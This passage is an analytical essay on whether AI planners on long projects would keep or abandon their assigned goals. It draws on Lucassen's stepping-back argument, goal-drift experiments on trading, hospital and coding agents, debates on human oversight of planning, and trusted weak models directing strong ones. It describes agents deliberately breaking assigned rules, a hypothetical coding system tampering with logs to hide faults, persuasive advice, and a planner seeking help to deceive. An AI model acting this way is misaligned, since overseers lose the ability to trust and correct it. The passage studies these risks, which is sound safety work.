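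The argument is about "unreflectively aligned" systems, which behave well but would stop if they thought hard about their own values. Most current training aims for nothing stronger. Rewarding a chatbot for being helpful and harmless makes it friendly more often and harder to provoke, but developers don't know what it would value after long philosophical reflection. James Lucassen still thinks this aim is more promising than trying to build a system whose values survive any amount of reflection. Those values would have to be very precisely right from the start, or the system would need a delicate arrangement of preferences that let people change its goals later. However, an unreflectively aligned system will only keep behaving well if it avoids some thoughts.

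### From dropping a solvent to questioning the assignment

According to the argument, long projects require stepping back from the current subgoal, and this skill will generalise widely. Somebody working on a maths problem may give up a proof technique, then the lemma they were trying to prove, then the whole problem to get a snack. A moment later, they may stop feeling for the light switch and fetch a phone for light. The same skill helps each time, so practice on almost any task improves it. A model would get much more varied practice at stepping back than at chemistry, so it should also apply that skill more widely.

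What would the model learn, exactly? Suppose its aims form a stack in which each aim serves the one above it. If aim g serves aim G, and best(G) is what the planner would choose if it looked at G afresh, then the optimal rule is

step back from g if and only if best(G) ≠ g.

This is essentially the standard that Parsons and colleagues gave for their robots. The rule is simple and would save almost any agent time, so a model might well learn something like it. It also contains no instruction to stop partway up the stack.

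| Aim | What the aim serves | When the rule says to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Tune one mixture | The solvent family | The mixture conducts badly |
| Develop the solvent family | The 1,000-charge target | Week 6, when a worker finds the corrosion |
| Reach 1,000 charges | What the company wants | Week 25, when the main customer starts to prefer fast charging |
| Do what the company wants | Perhaps some further value of the planner's own | Whenever fresh thought about that value would favour something else |

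A planner that gives up the solvent family is only dropping a subgoal. It begins to question its assignment when it asks whether 1,000 charges is the right target, but it can ask the company about that. If it asks whether to do what the company wants at all, the company's answer doesn't settle the question. By definition, an unreflectively aligned planner would change its aims if it thought about that question, so the rule tells it to think about it.

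The last step is that the change would be for the worse. Training leaves a model with many separate inclinations, which sometimes conflict. For example, an honest report on the corrosion might lead the company to cancel a project that would have helped many people. People who notice such conflicts often look for a simple principle to resolve them, which may lead them to accept startling conclusions in other cases. An AI system might do the same and reach stranger conclusions, because its principle would depend on the details of inclinations unlike a person's.

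One reader who found the earlier steps strong thought this step was weak. It may be enough, without any inner conflict, that the planner learned a slightly wrong goal, which matched the intended one only in the situations that training covered. If its attempts at a hard problem keep failing, it will step back further and explore unfamiliar situations, where the difference between the two goals starts to matter.

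The previous step also has a gap, because the rule covers only aims that serve something else. A planner that obeys for the sake of some further value can return to that value and reconsider whether to obey. But the planner that Carlsmith describes values following instructions safely as an end in itself, so stepping back from its subgoals would lead it only to its instructions. The argument therefore assumes that developers will produce the first, more fragile kind of obedience. They may, but a planner's ability to drop subgoals doesn't show that they will.

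### How far people re-examine their own aims

Lucassen is quite unsure of the argument himself, because it needs all four of its steps to be right. Even if each step had an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance. He also distrusts intuitive claims that an AI system can't have some ability without a humanlike trait. His impression was that such claims usually turn out wrong, though he looked for a concrete example for ten minutes and didn't find one.

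People also seem to be a counterexample. They do excellent research while following default careers for years, and they are much better at abandoning a proof technique than at asking whether they should be mathematicians. If AI systems were similar, developers could probably keep them on track with a modest ability to read their thoughts.

The reader who disliked the last step gave an example of this, a neuroscience degree finished a couple of years after some reflection would have shown it was pointless. But the same reader argued that people usually step back when something fails, and that most life plans are too easy to fail visibly, while hard research fails constantly. Lucassen was going to reply that failures in his alignment research had never made him question working on alignment, but then realised that they had. He accepted that the analogy was weaker than he had thought. He thought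 this meant developers would have to block dangerous thoughts more often, not that blocking them was hopeless.

He suggested training models to notice small, recent mistakes quickly but mistakes in their highest aims slowly, and restarting a model that got stuck. The reader answered that this would limit the model's ability to solve problems. In the electrolyte search, for example, the choice of solvent family was an early mistake near the top of the plan, and a planner slow to notice such mistakes would keep tuning mixtures. The company would want a planner that reconsiders only what is below the project goal, and nobody knows whether training can be that precise.

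### Tests of the argument

Lucassen proposed four kinds of test:

- Copy a model partway through a long task, let one copy continue and make the other reconsider. A model that steps back optimally would do so unprompted in just those cases where the second copy changes its plan.
- Repeat this on tasks for which the model had no long-horizon training, to see whether the skill carries over.
- Try to remove a skill in one area without damaging it in others.
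- Try to stop a model from having a particular thought. For instance, ask it for the prime factors of 20 and prevent it from writing "10". A model that still gets the right answer, perhaps by spelling out "ten", has found a way round the block. Longer tests would show whether such blocks gradually ruin the model's other work.

Lucassen and colleagues ran preliminary tests of two risk factors, stepping back by this rule and having unstable preferences. They checked whether models switched methods at the right time, for example while solving quadratic equations, and whether the models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). Among models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, the more capable ones tended to show more of both risk factors. This gives the argument a little support, but switching methods on an equation is very different from reconsidering whether to obey, and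 these models are now old. Neither risk factor covers whether developers could stop a model from applying the skill to its values.

### What agents do with an assigned goal

More evidence comes from experiments on goal drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its assigned goal over a long run. Drift would support the argument only if the agent had thought about its goal and come to prefer another. An agent might also drift because it loses track of the goal or copies the behaviour that already fills its context.

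Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They prompted each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received bad news and emails from unhappy investors that pressed it towards the other goal, but none directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

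With a plain prompt, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. When the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal, the drift almost disappeared. The agents had probably been unsure how much weight to give the goal and had not rejected it.

A second experiment was more like re-planning. The agent's real goal was low emissions, but the prompt told it to pursue profit first, until the fund met a condition such as reaching a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch to low emissions in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest runs, though, it was sometimes slow to sell the old ones. Drift in this experiment meant failing to step back from a subgoal that had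 served its purpose, much like a planner that keeps tuning the corroding solvents. This is the opposite of the fault that Lucassen's argument predicts.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies, as it would if the agent were copying its own past behaviour. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

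They also asked the agents to state their goals at the end. In the version that combined the switch with outside pressure, GPT-4o mini named a goal at odds with its real one in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers could be a sign of new goals, but a model whose context is full of its own profitable trades may just infer its goal from them.

### Newer models inherit drift

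In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original test on successors to these models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and found almost no drift in 30 steps. They then had the same models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Over the next ten steps, several kept drifting, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble acting on it.

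After inheriting a run in which the goal had changed, many models invested new money according to the current goal but failed to sell the stocks left over from the old one. An agent that had adopted the old goal would have no reason to invest the new money correctly.

Another of their experiments resembles changing the electrolyte target in week 25. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, as a planner with its own goal might. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these two models had missed the change or had decided to follow the earlier context. However, the version of Claude that reasons first switched well. If reflection made agents abandon their instructions, extra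 reasoning should have made Claude worse at switching.

In a hospital simulation, the models had a more obvious reason to object. They were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models still followed the instruction for 45 steps, even though the administration sent messages urging them to treat the sickest first. Perhaps they saw that no real patients were at risk. But a model with a strong tendency to check its assignment against its values had ample opportunity to do so here.

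### When an agent does prefer other values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, come closest to showing an agent giving up an assignment for its own values. They gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Under one rule, the agent had to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check. In some runs, code comments contained arguments against the rule.

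With such comments, the share of runs in which GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. Another model read the agent's messages and judged these violations deliberate. When comments argued for speed, the agent rarely broke the opposite rule, which required the check. It therefore drifted towards a value it had presumably learned in training, and copying earlier behaviour cannot explain why the drift started. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either rule in this experiment. In others, Haiku drifted towards security and privacy, and Grok drifted away from privacy when comments urged it to.

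This looks like an agent weighing its instructions against something else. It is weaker evidence that the agent reconsidered them unprompted, because most of the deliberate violations needed pressure from the comments. Some comments were presented as coming from security reviewers or as reporting a warning from the legal department, so the agent could reasonably have taken them as news about what the company wanted. Similarly, an electrolyte planner that stops an experiment after finding a safety officer's note in the plan record may still have the goal of doing what the company wants. It may simply believe, because of a real or forged note, that the company's wishes have changed.

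*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a 2026 study, finds no accepted criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. A commander would want an agent to change its priorities in response to new intelligence but not to act on a misreading of the order, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which has happened.

### Changing the plan while keeping the goal

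The longest of these runs separate the two kinds of revision fairly well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 3D browser games from written specifications. Each game took hours and around a thousand model calls, and the agents' contexts filled up and had to be condensed several times. Afterwards, a language model reviewed samples of the agents' actions and judged whether each one still served the task and whether it followed the agent's original plan.

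Over full runs, between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions served the task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% towards the end, but every sampled action still served the task. Most departures were for work approved after the agent wrote the plan. Kimi K3 had the lowest score in any part of a run, 84.5% in the first quarter, but it did better later. Many of its lapses were breaches of procedure, such as starting to write code when it should only have been planning.

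These agents revised their plans but kept their goals, which is what the company would want from its planner. But a game specification gives an agent little reason to question its assignment, and a reviewer that looks for actions unrelated to the game would not notice an agent that still did the task while coming to prefer a different goal. Stable goals also carry a risk, since Menon and colleagues note that deceptive agents are less dangerous while they can't keep a goal for long.

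Some other failures on long runs look more like inattention. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where an agent acts on an old version of a fact or rule even though the current version is in its context. An electrolyte planner with this fault might read about the corrosion in week 6 and order more of the same solvent in week 8. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulated vending-machine businesses in which every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop and rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly related to how full the context was, so a larger memory might not prevent them.

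Drift towards new goals would probably look different. In a scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write, agents' memories grow until their situation no longer resembles anything in training. Developers correct the agents, but the drift returns, and each correction works a little less well than the last. Nobody has observed this in the experiments above. The scenario suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. A clear reminder should help an agent that has lost track of its goal, and a clean context should help one that is copying old behaviour, but an agent that had come to prefer another goal might drift again after both.

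### Would a fresh start help?

None of these drift experiments stopped an agent midway, restarted it from its written goal and compared it with a copy that kept the full history. The takeover runs come close, because the same models that inherited drift from GPT-4o mini had almost none when they began with a clean context. But those clean-context runs also began with an empty portfolio, while a restarted planner would inherit the state of the project, including any bad decisions, and whatever earlier calls had written in the plan record.

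Some evidence suggests that a written commitment helps keep an agent to its plan. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports that when researchers removed an agent's stored commitment and changed nothing else, the agent abandoned its plan at essentially every step. The experiment doesn't show that the plan was any good, because the agent never succeeded at its task either way.

The effect of a restart also depends on what information is kept. *The Horizon Gap* warns that condensing an agent's context can silently erase constraints. If the summary for week 20 kept the 1,000-charge target but left out the limit on outside laboratory time, a fresh planner could break the limit without having drifted. The method in *ContextEcho* (2026) could be adapted to test this. It branches 57 long coding sessions at several points, including before and after the context was condensed, while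 keeping the model the same. So far it has measured whether models depart from their usual manner as assistants, which even leading models sometimes do. A version for planners could add a branch that starts with only the written goal and the project's current state, then test whether the planner in that branch can still identify the routes the company has forbidden.

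## Can people keep the planning role?

The most direct way to avoid an AI planner with its own goals is to have people do the planning. People could easily do this in the electrolyte search. If one result in twenty calls for a change of plan, the project's 50 tasks a week lead to two or three such decisions, and a chemist could spend a day on each. The corrosion finding in week 6 would take longer. But 300 of the remaining tasks are unrelated to the corroding solvents, so the workers have six weeks of useful work while the chemists decide what to do.

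People would have far less time in a project with thousands of AI workers. A company may also not want its staff to plan at all if its AI systems plan better than they do.

### Why strategy can wait for people

Drexler expects people to keep the highest-level decisions even when AI systems far surpass them at most kinds of thinking. A system that guides a missile or trades shares has to act faster than any person can, so competition favours handing such tactical decisions to machines. A strategy guides action over months or years, and its quality matters more than how quickly it was chosen. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow fast action. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for overwhelming strikes at short notice.

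People can also benefit from superior AI judgement without handing over the decision. A system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options, and in an emergency a leader could quickly pick one by instinct. People can approve a strategy that allows flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, and revise it when their circumstances or preferences change. Drexler therefore thinks that handing over decisions at higher and higher levels would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

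He applies the same thinking to biomedical research, which has a very broad goal. Soares had given the example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers building such a system, because biomedical research consists of many different jobs, from modelling cells to comparing funding proposals, which separate AI systems could do. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutional rules often already require. AI tools could describe each research plan's likely effects on people and predict which plans people would object to, so that the overseers knew which ones to examine.

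This keeps people in charge but doesn't clearly make them the planner. An ethics board can forbid an experiment without deciding which line of research should replace it. Drexler expects AI to automate managerial tasks as well as technical ones. Readers of his report have disagreed about whether he would consider it safe to ask an AI service for a plan to cure cancer, or think people would have to break the goal into smaller ones first.

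Drexler's account of AI research leaves the same gap. People can participate in the research, which may delay it. They can guide it by setting objectives and assessing results. Or they can monitor it, watching where information and resources go in case they need to intervene. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow basic AI research, because both can happen outside the cycle of experiments. (He expects much more human involvement to be necessary in many projects that act directly on the world, such as the electrolyte search.) But some of the guidance he describes is feedback that helps "R&D-management components" allocate resources. If one of these components drops a line of research and starts another, it is the re-planner, and people control only the project's goal.

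### Advice that gains nothing by persuading

People choosing from a list of options also need those options to be presented honestly. Drexler proposes optimising AI advice for how well it would work if people followed it, rather than for the actual results. Those results also depend on whether people accept the advice, so optimising for them would reward persuasion.

In this example, a plan gives the battery project a 60% chance of success if the company accepts it, and the project ends if the company rejects it. The company accepts the plan half the time if the adviser describes the risks frankly, and 90% of the time if the adviser plays them down. An adviser rewarded for overall success scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for describing the risks frankly and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for playing them down. An adviser rewarded for success given acceptance scores 0.6 either way, so it has no reason to play down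 the risks.

A re-planner is a harder case because it gives advice every week. If its reward assumes that the company accepts this week's list, it has no reason to oversell that list, but it still has a reason to write vague reports now so that the company is less likely to cancel the project in week 20. To remove that reason too, the reward would have to assume that the company also lets the project continue, or it would have to ignore later weeks altogether, as MONA does, which loses some performance.

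Drexler warns that competition could favour manipulation. If customers choose the adviser whose advice appeals to them most, developers will have a reason to make advice appealing even when it is harmful.

### Could people with short-term tools match an AI planner?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that an AI system with long-term goals would have little advantage over people who use short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They argue that a powerful system with long-term goals could take control from people only if it could beat people who have powerful short-term systems on their side.

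Barak and Edelman's main reason for doubt is that superior thinking helps less as the horizon gets longer. Complex weather models are much better than simple ones at forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics. They also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much. They argue that if leadership mainly required processing information well, such leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

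Barak and Edelman think a company could make good use of an AI adviser that explains how a decision will improve something people can measure. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be justified only by working through an enormous tree of moves and replies. The strategy would pay off only if the company kept following it, so the board would have to trust the system blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this, or that such strategies work in a world this unpredictable.

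However, chess also suggests that people's contribution may not last. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person and a program working together could beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of the essay thought the test scores proved little. If companies also choose leaders for their charisma or experience, the leaders' average score will be lower even if intelligence helps at every level. Vanessa Kosoy objected to the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather, because resources and technology accumulate over time. The second laboratory in the electrolyte search illustrates her point. It repays its cost in five weeks whichever solvent works, so a planner can gain from looking ahead without predicting any chemistry.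 Barak replied that fairly simple rules capture the predictable part of the distant future, and that people can use simple rules too. This is true of the laboratory, since a person can do the calculation in a minute.

The essay gives less support to human planning in research than in business. Barak and Edelman count a scientific paper as a short-term product because others can judge it on its merits. In their view, thinking ability matters most over medium horizons, as in engineering and medicine. A 40-week search for an electrolyte probably belongs with these, so an AI planner would have its largest advantage on such a project. One reader of Barak and Edelman replied that science also needs long-term strategies. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but its usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman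 turned it into a proof.

Part of their argument is also out of date. They wrote when reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, and expected its training signal to shrink exponentially as tasks got longer, because any step might lead to a dead end. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, a system gets through 10 steps 60% of the time but 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train lead models such as Kimi K2.5 on whole tasks, though 40-week projects are still far too long to train on.

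Even if people do all the planning, their AI tools may not stay short-horizon. One commenter imagined a company that trains a coding system on how well its code seems to work in the first hour. The system learns to hide faults by tampering with the logs. When the company finds out months later, it trains the system against these incidents. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that somebody will later discover. The second lesson requires a long horizon, even though the company only wanted good code.

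### The redundant chief executive

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that people would lose the planning role through ordinary efforts to be efficient. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep paying them. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler considers this danger more relevant than other threats from AI.

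An AI planner could make projects much faster. In a 40-week software project, people might spend four weeks on planning decisions while everyone else waits. If AI workers did the other 36 weeks of work a hundred times faster, the project would take about 4.4 weeks, and even faster workers couldn't bring it below four. If an AI planner also made the decisions a hundred times faster, the project would take less than three days.

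This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The electrolyte search would gain much less from a faster planner, since charging a cell 1,000 times takes months no matter who plans the work. Drexler's claim that strategy can wait is therefore most convincing where experiments are slow.

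A human reviewer can also appear to make results worse. Suppose that 99% of an AI planner's proposals are good, and that a reviewer catches half of the bad ones but also rejects 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, she stops 50 bad plans and blocks 198 good ones. A company that looked only at its average results might remove her. But she could be worth keeping if even one of those 50 bad plans would have hidden serious problems from the company.

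In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one commenter asked how easily a "human with AI advisor" would turn into an "AI with a human peripheral". Another replied that firms run by people would have an advantage because others would trust them more. That trust might slow the change Ngo predicts, but firms can gain it by putting a person visibly in charge, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that person makes the decisions. Legally required human approval gives stronger protection, because a hospital, for example, can't skip it to save money. But such laws usually cover particular risky steps, such as a trial on patients, not the choice of what to research next.

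### How many people would it take?

The number of people a project needs depends on how often its findings call for a new plan. If N workers take T hours for each task, a fraction p of the results needs a planning decision, and each decision takes d hours, then the number of people who must be deciding at any moment is

N × p × d / T.

All the values in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration:

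| Workers | Task length | Results that need a new plan | Time per decision | People deciding at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 5% | 15 minutes | 6 |
| 30,000 | 2 hours | 5% | 15 minutes | 188 |
| 30,000 | 2 hours | 1% | 15 minutes | 38 |
| 30,000 | 2 hours | 5% | 1 hour | 750 |
| 30,000 | 16 hours | 5% | 15 minutes | 23 |

In the first row, the workers finish 500 tasks an hour, of which 25 need a decision. If the workers run day and night while people work 40 hours a week, the company needs to employ about 26 planners. In the second row, it needs nearly 800.

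A company that can run 30,000 workers could perhaps afford 800 planners, but getting them to agree would be harder. While one planner spends 15 minutes on a decision, the others make about 187 more, any of which might affect that decision. Cursor's AI planners duplicated each other's work, and human planners at this pace could easily do the same.

Fifteen minutes is also optimistic for a finding like the corrosion. A log as long as those in KC and Budathoki's programming tests would take a person about an hour to read in full. In 15 minutes, the planner could read a summary and a short list of options, but at 750 decisions an hour, a model would almost certainly have to write them.

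Most of the apparent saving in people from longer tasks comes from workers that deal with surprises themselves, which makes each of them a small re-planner with a longer horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Going by the table's last row, 30,000 workers on tasks of that length would need only 23 people. But a 16-hour task contains as much work as eight two-hour tasks. If each of those had a 5% chance of turning up something that called for a new plan, the chance that the long task turns up at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Referring all of these cases to people would take about 158 people.

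### Which decisions can move down?

People can safely leave some decisions to AI planners because they have, in effect, already made those decisions. The company might approve three solvents and the order in which to try them, or allow a lower-level planner to repeat failed measurements within a budget. It could not have approved a response to the corrosion in advance, because nobody foresaw the corrosion. A reasonable rule would require planners to refer a change to a person if it drops a subgoal, exceeds a budget or affects another part of the project.

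Small changes can still add up to a new plan. If a lower-level planner may replace 10% of the plan each week without asking, less than half of the original could remain after seven weeks, even though no person chose the new plan. The company could prevent this by limiting the total change since a person last approved the plan, rather than the change each week.

Something must also decide which findings to refer to people. If AI planners handled 99% of the decisions in the example with 30,000 workers, two people could handle the rest. But the corrosion report would reach them only if a model recognised that it mattered to more than one set of test cells, so the model would be doing part of the planner's job.

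People could check a random sample of the decisions the model did not refer to them. Checking 1% would take about two more people. Over time they would learn how often the model makes mistakes, but they would miss any particular mistake 99% of the time.

### Choosing and approving

Whoever drafts the options may hold more of the planning role than the person who picks one. Suppose that after the corrosion report, a model finds forty defensible ways to proceed and shows the company three, each based on a different family of solvents. The company makes the final decision, but the model has already ruled out 37 options, including some the company might have preferred, such as keeping the cells cool, adding a protective coating or ending the project.

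Drexler suggests judging options by whether another option is at least as good in every respect and better in some. An adviser could leave out options that are worse in this sense without deciding how much the company should care about cost compared with risk. But when options differ in cost, speed, risk and likely performance, dozens might remain, and something would still have to choose the few that a person has time to read. The company could require every list to include stopping the project, or have its chemists write down their own ideas before they see the model's.

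People have a larger part in Drexler's sketch of an AI service for engineering design. The service discusses with them what they want, turns it into a technical specification, and then generates, simulates and scores designs. People can refine their objectives as the work proceeds. Drexler thinks this oversight adds value, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. Their involvement works well for deciding whether 1,000 charges is still the right target. It helps less with finding another solvent, because the company knows what the battery should do but not what chemistry would achieve it.

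People can also contribute more if they see the work in progress. Lackenby was able to repair the proof from Google DeepMind's mathematics workbench because he read the rejected draft. He probably couldn't have done so if he had only been able to approve or reject the project's final report.

The share of plans a person approves unchanged doesn't show whether she is exercising judgement. A chemist who accepts 98% of the planner's lists may have an excellent planner, or she may have stopped reading. The company could test this by planting 20 flawed lists among 1,000. If she catches 18, her approval is a real check. If she catches two, the planner is effectively making the decisions, even though she signs each list. She also needs to be free to refuse a list without getting into trouble for the delay.

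### Who directs research at an AI company?

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the second highest, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels.

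At the highest level, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached this level. Claude can therefore "lead" a task, in Anthropic's sense, even when a person chose the task.

These figures don't show who does the re-planning. If asked to make a training program faster, Claude could change subgoals many times before a person looked at the result. Claude might also have suggested the task, and a person might only have agreed to it. Anthropic reported the figures about itself, based on internal records such as Slack messages.

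Anthropic also reported that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. These agents may not resemble workers on two-hour tasks, so 188 is only a rough estimate of how many human planners they would need.

Anthropic's description of its monitoring gives a better idea of how much people see. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Software therefore chooses the few cases people look at, as it would if a model decided which findings to refer to human planners. The figures cover safety checks, so they don't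 measure how many planning decisions people made.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future that Anthropic thinks it is heading towards, in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Suppose that each AI worker does the work of one person, each task takes two hours, 5% of tasks need a planning decision, and each decision takes a person 15 minutes. Directing 10,000 workers would then keep about 63 of the 100 people busy with planning decisions. Directing 100,000 would take 625 people, more than six times the company's staff. The staff could still decide what to research and how much to spend, but AI systems would have to handle most findings like the corrosion.

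## Can a weaker, trusted model hold the planning role?

If people can't make the planning decisions fast enough, a company could give those decisions to a trusted model, one it judges too weak or too well understood to be a serious danger. The strongest models would do only two-hour tasks. The trusted model would keep the project goal and the plan record through all 40 weeks of the electrolyte search and choose each week's tasks. Even if it had distant goals, it would lack the skill to pursue them against the company's wishes, and the models with that skill would never have a long project of their own.

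The company has little reason to trust the planner more than the workers unless the planner is clearly weaker. But if it is much weaker, it may not be able to interpret the workers' reports.

A weak model can store the goal, file reports and send out tasks. Responding to the corrosion report in week 6 is harder. The planner could not have done the analysis itself, but it has to decide whether to believe the result, since a contaminated sample might give the same reading. It then has to work out how much of the plan is affected and choose between proposals for what to do instead. A strong model could help with each step, but only if the planner knows there is something to ask about.

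### Small models that direct larger ones

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) trained to direct much larger models. For each question, the small model can search the web, run code or call another model, including GPT-5, and it reads each result before choosing its next step. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools. It also did slightly better than GPT-5 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles (76.3% against 74.0%), and on a test of using tools to help customers (80.2% against 77.7%). It cost about 9 cents a question, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.

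Most of this ability came from the models it directed. Qwen3-8B, the model that Su and colleagues started from, scored 3.2% on the exam alone and 4.7% with search and code. With access to the larger models, it scored 30.6% before any special training, largely by calling GPT-5, which it did about six times per task on average across the three tests. Training cut this to 1.6 calls and raised the exam score by another 6.5 points, so the small model learned something about which models to call and when.

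The same figures are a reason to doubt that a weak planner is too weak to be dangerous. A company that tested the planner alone might find that it can answer 3% of the exam, but in use it can answer 37%. If the planner had a reason to deceive the company and could not work out how, it could ask a worker. Its weakness is reassuring only if the workers would refuse such requests or somebody would notice them.

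Sakana AI has built two small coordinators. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a short plan for each problem. The plan specifies each step, which of seven models will do it, and which earlier answers that model may read. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TRINITY*, used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained fewer than 20,000 of them. At each turn, this coordinator picks a larger model and gives it one of three roles, but writes no instructions. A thinker plans, a worker does part of the job, and a verifier decides whether the answer is good enough.

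| System | Size of the directing model | What training rewarded | Limit on each task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra, Su and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | A correct final result, then low cost, speed and the user's preferences | 50 turns, about 8 minutes on average | 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 35.1% for GPT-5 with tools |
| Conductor, Nielsen and colleagues | 7 billion | A correct final answer, with half marks for a usable plan that failed | Five steps, three on average | 83.9% on LiveCodeBench (programming problems), against 82.9% for GPT-5 |
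| TRINITY, Xu and colleagues | 0.6 billion | A correct final answer | Five turns | 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a record at the time |

None of these tests required re-planning over days. Each problem came with a fixed goal and a way to check the result. The Conductor normally writes its whole plan before any worker starts, so it can't respond to what the workers find. In one experiment, Nielsen and colleagues let it read the outcome and write a second plan. Its score on BigCodeBench, another programming test, rose from 37.8% to 40.0%. GPT-5 had done worse than expected on these problems, and in the second round the Conductor gave more of the work to models from Anthropic and Google. Its score on a mathematics competition did not change. This was re-planning on a very small scale, and the problem stayed the same throughout.

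Sakana AI has since built a product called Fugu on this research. The company's June 2026 announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes early users who ran it on data science research with little or no human help, while Fugu interpreted failures and revised its approach. Sakana AI had earlier called the coordinating model small. These projects sound much closer to the electrolyte search, but the company gives no durations or measured results for them, so it is hard to know how much re-planning they needed.

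All three research systems learned from how whole tasks ended. Su and colleagues gave no reward unless the task was solved. Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly different versions of the coordinator and combines the ones that do best. So these planners are weak but not myopic, even if their horizon is only a few minutes. Training by imitation would avoid this, but it did substantially worse than evolution when Xu and colleagues tried it.

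### A cheap model that asks for advice

A small planner can also do most of the work itself and consult a stronger model only about hard decisions. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes this arrangement and gives the company's own test results. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with advice from the much stronger Opus 4.6. The higher score was still 29% below that of Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, working without advice. Sonnet gained less from the same adviser, 2.7 percentage points on a set of software repairs, but each task became 11.9% cheaper.

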